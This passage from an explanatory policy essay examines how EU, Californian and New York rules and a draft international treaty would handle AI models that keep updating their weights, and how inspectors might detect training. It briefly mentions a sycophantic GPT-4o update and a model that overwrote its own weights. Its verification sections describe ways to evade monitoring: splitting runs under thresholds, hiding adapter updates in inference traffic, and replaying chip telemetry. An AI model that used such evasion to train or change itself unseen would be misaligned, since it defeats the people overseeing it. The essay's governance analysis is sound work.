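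Even then, an assessment of one system can miss harm in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the scoring program retrains it on a larger group of patients, as its approved plan allows. The scores become more accurate, but the alarm program was tested with the old ones and may now perform worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. A ban on weight updates would have prevented that failure, but the hospital would have kept a less accurate risk score.

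### Dates after the Omnibus

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 after complaints that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay is meant to leave time for the standards to be written. Companies therefore cannot break these rules for at least a year, and the exemption for planned learning is untested.

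The rules for general-purpose models kept an earlier timetable and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that drifts as it learns, would probably not be high-risk, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The relevant duties for CodeBot are those on general-purpose models. Providers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

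The Act does not specify who owes these duties after someone else retrains the model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding.

If the original provider retrains a model, it is still the same model. The Commission treats all training from the start of the main pretraining run onwards, including training after release, as part of one model's lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore retrain a GPT model every night without creating a new one under the Act. It would have to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

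A downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes the model, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is computing power:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

For an original trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is at 3.3 × 10²⁴. The example adapter run takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹, so a modifier would need

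3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 79,000

such runs to reach it. At one run every hour, that would take nine years, and at $80 a run it would cost about $6.3 million.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, and the original does not pose systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²². Reaching it would still take 794 of the example runs, or more than two years at one run a night.

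The Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating modifiers as providers. Its *General FAQ* states that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning will not meet the threshold. A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case all the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

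Cursor would probably cross this threshold. Its own training accounts for 85 per cent of the computing behind Composer 2.5, which is 5.7 times the computing used to train the original Kimi model and 17 times the amount needed to make Cursor a provider. From then on, Composer would be Cursor's model, and every later update would be part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission would know to ask Cursor about the updates but would have no reason to object to their frequency.

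With hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear whether the provider or the customer is modifying the model. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. By that test, OpenAI seems to be the modifier on the fine-tuning service it is closing, while the customer may be the modifier on Tinker, which lets customers download their adapters.

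### Whether small updates add up

A company that retrains nightly makes hundreds of small modifications a year. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from an international law firm, notes that the guidelines do not settle whether to add successive modifications together. The guidelines refer to the computing used for "the modification", in the singular, which suggests judging each one separately. But they also define training compute as a total, and the threshold would be pointless if a company could avoid it by splitting one large run into four.

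Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the line never applies to the original provider. But a provider whose model starts below 10²⁵ operations must keep a running total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will pass 10²⁵. A model released at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations can undergo about 2,400 example runs before its provider has to report it.

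artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes an approach that would have applied similar addition to downstream modifiers. For an original without systemic risk, the modifier would have added its own computing to the original's and become a provider if the sum exceeded 10²⁵. The final guidelines use the one-third line instead. The additive approach would have caught a small modifier who happened to start from a model just under the threshold, while letting someone who doubled the training of a much smaller model go free.

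Adding updates together would change nothing for most users. Someone who retrains a 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens every night uses about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a year and would take nearly 22,000 years to reach a third of 10²⁵. The question matters mainly to a company of Cursor's size that spreads its training over many months.

More fundamentally, computing power is a poor measure of what an update does. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to develop its abilities, and Fan and colleagues edited weights directly, without a training run. The Commission chose training compute because a company can easily work it out from the number of weights and the amount of data, but it concedes that this is an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach.

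The guidelines suggest that the original provider is responsible for smaller changes. They hold those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such extensive retraining will alter the systemic risk. This implies that a provider can be expected to foresee the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, and so should consider them before releasing a model with systemic risk.

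### The Code of Practice and enforcement since August

Most large developers have agreed to show their compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it gives the Commission a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines this explanation, for example by training it further, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

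This is the closest European law comes to a rule against untested updates, but the company decides which changes are material. OpenAI might well have judged that the flattering version of GPT-4o needed no new assessment, since it had looked good in tests. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a company could make about 880 updates between two six-monthly reports without any single one being material. The next report would still have to describe the accumulated drift. Companies that do not sign can expect more questions from the Commission, including about how they have modified their models.

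Live testing could open another gap. The Act exempts testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE finds it unclear how this applies to the A/B tests that companies routinely run on their users. The Act sets a procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems but appears to set none for general-purpose models. Under a lenient reading, a company could serve a newly trained version to a tenth of its customers every day and classify each version as a test.

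The guidelines are stricter about internal use. They count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. An agent that learns every night while helping to build Anthropic's next model might therefore be covered, though Anthropic could argue that its research is not essential to a service it already sells.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are enough to investigate a pipeline like Cursor's, and companies that build on a model can prompt an investigation by filing a complaint.

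As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expected to intensify after August, and keeps its formal powers for cases where cooperation fails. The discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned a model that changed after release.

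### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, a point the European guidelines leave open. But a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing power themselves, so someone who adds an adapter to a frontier model takes on no duties under the law.

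A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company that updated its model nightly and compared each version only with the previous night's might never find a substantial change. Breaking the law, including by not following its own framework, can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

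New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for frontier models. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its answers, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

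Both states' laws focus on a few large companies and mainly require them to disclose what they do. European law also covers some downstream companies, so a retailer that retrains a recruitment system can become its provider. But like the state laws, the European rules for general-purpose models apply to almost no small modifiers. The $80 update would not break the rules on general-purpose or frontier models in any of these places.

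### Who should pay for what a model learns

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that learning in use weakens both main approaches to regulating AI. The first attaches duties to models above a certain size. If models gain abilities while people use them, training compute becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous, and pre-release audits go out of date. There could eventually be at least as many different models as users.

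The alternative is to regulate AI developers and how they manage risk. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks this would also become less effective, because the important changes would happen after the developer finished its work. Developers now understand the models best and control what they can do. If models learned during use, developers would lose part of that control to people who know much less.

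In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for months, and the model learns to discriminate against customers, though no one intended it. The agent caused the change but had little chance of noticing it. The developer could have tested for discrimination but no longer controlled the weights, and the software company is somewhere in between. Wilf-Townsend does not say which of them should be responsible.

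The objection to developer-based rules is weaker when the developer hosts the model. If the insurance agent's version runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still test it every month, limit what it learns or restore an old checkpoint. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that much depends on where these models run, and he raises the possibility of regulating how developers let their models change. The Code of Practice already does some of this for the largest models.

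Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, would divide responsibility more sharply. In a 2026 column for Mint, he compares AI developers to electricity companies. Early household wiring gave people shocks and burned down houses, but the law came to hold the power company responsible only as far as the meter and left everything beyond it to the household. Matthan wants developers to build guardrails that survive continual learning, and would then end their liability for what users teach the model. Deployers, the people and businesses that use a learning model, would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm however careful they had been.

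This rule could work well for deployers such as law firms and hospitals, which can be found and sued and have money and insurance to cover damages. They would enable learning only where they expected the benefits to exceed the harm, and they would have a reason to keep checkpoints and test them. The rule attaches a financial risk to weight updates, while a frozen-weights rule would forbid them. An injured person would not have to prove carelessness, but would still have to show that the model caused the harm and that it was the kind of model that learns.

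One weakness of the electricity comparison is that a developer's choices affect how its model behaves long after delivery, including how easily the model learns to do harm. A power company supplies the same current to every household and cannot design that current so that it won't run a dangerous appliance.

European liability law takes a different approach from Matthan's. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer remains responsible for changes within its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be held liable as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial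 activity.

### The user who cannot be found or cannot pay

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model and retrains it at home every night for six months. The model becomes good at breaking into computers, and its owner uses it to attack a hospital, causing $10 million of damage.

The AI Act does little to help the hospital. The attacker used far too little computing power to count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Ordinary criminal law applies, but the police can't enforce it until they find the attacker.

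Under Matthan's rule the attacker would owe the full $10 million. What the attacker can expect to pay is much less:

expected payment = chance of being found × the smaller of the damage and the attacker's assets

If the chance of being found is one in ten and the attacker owns $50,000, the expected payment is $5,000, or 0.05 per cent of the damage. Strict liability raises neither the chance of being found nor the amount the attacker owns. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would help when a deployer is known but can't pay, though not when an attacker never buys a policy.

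On Matthan's terms, the hospital's claim against the company that published the weights would then depend on whether the company's guardrails endure. If developers must meet that standard, publishers of open weights would today remain liable for what strangers do with their models, because users can still cheaply retrain even the most resistant ones. But Matthan also writes that developers should be protected once they have done all that can be expected of them, which is a much easier test. A publisher that had tried the best available methods could pass it, and the hospital would bear the loss.

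Wilf-Townsend notes that suing users after the fact may not deter them if they are hard to detect or "judgment proof", meaning they have too little money to be worth suing. The responses he considers include continuous monitoring of models and closer attention to individual users, but he warns that monitoring could seriously invade people's privacy. Monitoring models on private hardware would also require access to the user's machine.

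That leaves rules for the publisher, which can be found and can usually pay. But the publisher loses control of the weights once they are public, so a law can influence only its decision to release them. Making publishers liable for all later harm would push them to keep their models closed, depriving many harmless users of models they can run and adapt themselves.

European law currently encourages publishers to let others modify their models. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone modify it, so a publisher that added a rule against updating the weights to its licence would lose the exemption.

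## The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: finding training runs by their computing power

Retraining a model in secret still requires chips, and very few factories make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that relies on this concentrated supply. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such AI. It does not propose freezing the weights of deployed models, but it limits further training of existing models, so its methods for finding hidden training could also help enforce a frozen-weights rule.

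The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips and inspect data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the numerical limits of the 2025 text. Scher and colleagues describe these limits as best guesses.

### What the draft limits

The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, whether it uses gradients or another "search/learning" method. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It probably also includes the direct edits by Fan and colleagues, whose model overwrote its own weights. Prompting does not count as training, so text memory would remain legal.

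Its limits depend on how many operations a run uses:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without asking.
- From 10²² upwards, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²³, nobody may carry out post-training, which means further training of an already trained model.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train at all, apart from exceptions that the agency grants for things like medical technology.

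These limits are strict for large developers. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The post-training limit is also 33 times lower than the threshold above which the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model trained with 10²⁵ operations as its provider.

To get approval, a developer must submit all its training code and data before the run starts. On-site inspectors from both countries must then agree in writing. The agency can approve some small changes to the procedure in advance, much as the FDA does with its change control plans. But because a developer cannot submit user conversations that have not happened yet, a model above 10²² operations could learn from its users only if the agency approved each batch of data as a new run or relaxed the requirement.

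The draft treats all further training of existing open-weight models as post-training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights they have downloaded, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications because those need many chips.

The draft therefore requires registration of any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. Governments would have to move registered clusters into monitored facilities, list their chips by serial number where possible, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The agency would also monitor chip factories to track new chips from production to installation.

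### The example run and the large developer

The example run, which trains an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.42 per cent of the draft treaty's lowest threshold of 10²². The run needs about eight H100s, and the treaty lets an owner have up to 16 without registering them. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At that speed, the example run would take about 44 minutes.

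A large developer that learns from its users is in a very different position. Suppose it handles 10 million sessions a day, averaging 2,000 tokens, and trains once on every token. Its model uses 41 billion weights for each token, as Thinking Machines' Inkling does. Each day's training then takes

6 × 41 billion × 20 billion = 4.9 × 10²¹ operations

The table compares this developer with someone who does one example run every night. It assumes that monitors add successive updates together.

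| Threshold | Example runs needed | Time at one example run a night | Time for the large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²², approval required | 238 | 8 months | 2 days |
| 10²³, post-training banned | 2,381 | 6.5 years | 20 days |
| 10²⁴, all training banned | 23,810 | 65 years | 203 days |

The large developer would need about 140 H100s running around the clock for the training alone, nearly nine times the registration limit. It would have registered its chips anyway, because it also needs them to serve 10 million sessions a day.

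With the same model, a smaller company that trained on 56,000 sessions a day would reach the approval threshold within a year. At 560,000 a day, it would reach the threshold for the post-training ban. But for a rule about continual learning, the method of counting matters more than the exact threshold, and the draft's definitions do not specify whether successive updates count as one run. If each day's update counted separately, a company would need 20 million sessions a day to reach even the approval threshold, and it could stay below that threshold by updating every hour.

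The draft restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its thresholds. An inspector might use this restriction against a company that splits its training into hourly jobs, but Cursor updated its model every few hours for engineering reasons, and other companies could claim the same motive.

Memory also limits what an unregistered cluster can train. Training every weight takes around 16 bytes per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model needs about 1,120 gigabytes, just under the registration limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Inkling, with 975 billion weights, would need about 15,600 gigabytes. An unregistered cluster could therefore retrain all of a medium-sized model, but could train only an adapter for one of the largest.

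The registration limit also protects the post-training ban less well than the overall ban. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the overall ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but only 73 days to reach the post-training threshold of 10²³.

### Six layers of verification

Once a cluster is registered, monitors still have to find out what it is being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers", or ways for countries to check each other's large AI projects. They believe each layer could work on its own if fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

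One layer uses security features built into the chips, such as the signed reports that could identify a model's weights. Two more use separate devices: network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electric power. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Countries would need little preparation to start using the layers that rely on people, but these layers work only if someone discloses a violation or an agency finds evidence of one. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and devices until research on them advances. They also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the example run uses eight chips for an afternoon.

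Employees could be especially useful in enforcing a frozen-weights rule. The engineer who built the update pipeline would know whether the training data came from customers, which can't be determined from power meter readings.

### Power

Training and inference use electricity differently. Inference only runs the model forwards, while each training step also runs backwards to compute the gradient and then updates the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together, pausing to exchange results. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a data centre's power use can fall from near full to 20 or 25 per cent within seconds and recover just as fast. Power use from inference varies more randomly.

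Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a meter on the facility's power supply to look for this cycle, which repeats about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they use a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight disguises hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs using that disguise over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result.

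All the power readings came from a simulation, so nobody yet knows how well the meter would work on a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger it. A bigger limitation for a frozen-weights rule is that Kimpson and colleagues looked for one dominant training run that took up 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. They included four fine-tuning jobs, each with a 1.25 per cent share, in the background of data centres both with and without the dominant run. A nightly adapter run in a large facility would be part of the background noise that their method is designed to ignore.

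A sensor on each chip can detect smaller jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The easiest moment to recognise was the weight update, when the chip's power briefly dips.

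They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The hardest to detect was mixing small adapter updates into ordinary inference, which is close to what a product that learned while serving customers would do. A detector that had not been trained on this disguise caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. With an added rule to check for the power dip, it caught at least 98 per cent.

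This is the most encouraging measurement for detecting small updates, but it comes from one chip and models with at most 21 billion weights, and every training recording contained at least one complete weight change. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) likewise counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains a complete step. If a service made one quick change to its adapter every hour, about one recording in 720 would contain it, so the probe would have to run continuously. An inspector would also need physical access to every chip.

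Chips can report their own power and memory use, which is much cheaper. In an earlier test that Gargiulo and Kulp cite, these readings exposed the disguise that was hardest to detect only 42.6 per cent of the time. The operator also controls the software that collects the readings and could replay readings recorded during permitted work.

### Traffic and memory

When many chips train one model together, they have to exchange gradients after each step, which requires much faster connections than inference does. The draft treaty would let the agency limit connection speeds in monitored facilities, so that chips could serve a model but not train one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a stricter version for a model split across several chips. Data could pass from the chips with the early layers to those with the later ones, but not back. Training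 would fail because gradients have to travel backwards. According to the paper, this would probably require custom networking equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around the restriction.

Neither idea would do much against adapters. At two bytes per number, a full set of gradients for a 70-billion-weight model is 140 gigabytes. Sending it would take 45 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft counts separate machines as one cluster. Gradients for the example adapter are about 0.55 gigabytes and would take less than a fifth of a second. If the operator compressed the base model so that the whole job fitted on one chip, no gradients would have to be sent between machines.

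Evidence from memory use has the same weakness. Full training takes about eight times as much memory as serving the same model, but training the example adapter adds only 4.4 gigabytes to the 140 that the base model occupies. A busy server's memory use could easily vary by more than that as conversations start and finish.

### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also have operators declare everything their chips do, then rerun part of that work themselves to check the declaration. Karvonen and colleagues have tested this method for inference. For training, an inspector would load a saved checkpoint, rerun the next few training steps on the logged data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

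This would help enforce a frozen-weights rule because it would link new weights to the data that produced them. An inspector who could reproduce Tuesday's weights from Monday's weights and a file of customer conversations would have direct proof of a forbidden update. But Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data that an operator has designed to fool such checks.

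Operators could also leave the forbidden work out of their declarations. To catch this, Baker and colleagues would estimate a data centre's total computing from its power use and compare it with the declared total. This would work well for a large hidden run. But at the rate assumed for the example run, 1,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations in a day, so an error of just 1 per cent in the estimate could hide eight example runs a day.

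### When a model trains while it serves

Most of these methods assume that a chip is doing either training or inference. Tandon and colleagues' model does both in a single request, because it trains some of its layers while it processes a document. A probe might correctly detect a weight change every thousand tokens. Whether that change breaks a frozen-weights rule depends on whether the program saves the new weights after the session, and the power trace would be almost the same either way.

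Temporary changes to the weights would also count as training under the treaty, because its definition of a training run does not require anyone to keep the result. Every long document a customer uploads could therefore be a small training run.

Reinforcement learning on live conversations also blurs the distinction between training a model and serving users. Cursor's model produced its own training examples by answering users, so part of its training was ordinary service. Only the later calculation of gradients looked different, and direct weight edits like those by Fan and colleagues omit that calculation.

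A regulator could require companies to train and serve models on separate machines. Inspectors could then treat any sign of training on a serving machine as a violation, and check the data on the training machines. This rule would suit a company like Cursor, which already sends new weights from its training system to its serving machines. But it would effectively outlaw designs like Tandon and colleagues', even when they discard their weight changes.

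### Objections and replies

Critics may object that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse it, but argue that an uncontrolled race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also suggest limiting the agency's authority and having several countries control it. The strength of their reply depends on how likely and how terrible one thinks superintelligence is, so it gives less support to inspecting data centres just to keep a shopping assistant from drifting. Monitoring the example run would be more intrusive, because it would have to extend to privately owned machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

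Another difficulty is that companies have already sold huge numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. They argue that large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can spot their buildings, power lines and heat, and that sales records and interviews can help find smaller ones. But the draft is inconsistent about how long this would take. The treaty's articles give countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while in an appendix, they expect clusters of 16 to 100 H100s to take up to two years.

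Computing thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a result that now takes 10²² operations would take

10²² ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹

which is almost exactly the size of the example run. To keep up, the authorities would have to lower the threshold to a level that hobbyists reach.

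Scher and colleagues would instead slow this trend by restricting research. Their draft would restrict work that significantly advances general models towards superintelligence or greatly reduces the computing power they need, but not work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A powerful new method of continual learning could be restricted even if each update were tiny. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. That seems feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies, but they acknowledge that a few people working with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

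The most immediate obstacle is a lack of political will. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. MIRI adds that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. This may be right, but it is no reason to expect agreement by any particular date.

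Their proposed path starts with smaller steps. The two countries would first track their own chips and begin research on verification, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together while negotiating limits. Joint tests could begin with outside power meters, which reveal less about a rival's models than copies of its code and data would. A country that agreed to such meters would accept checks on its largest training runs but could still let its companies update their products every night with adapters too small for the meters to detect.
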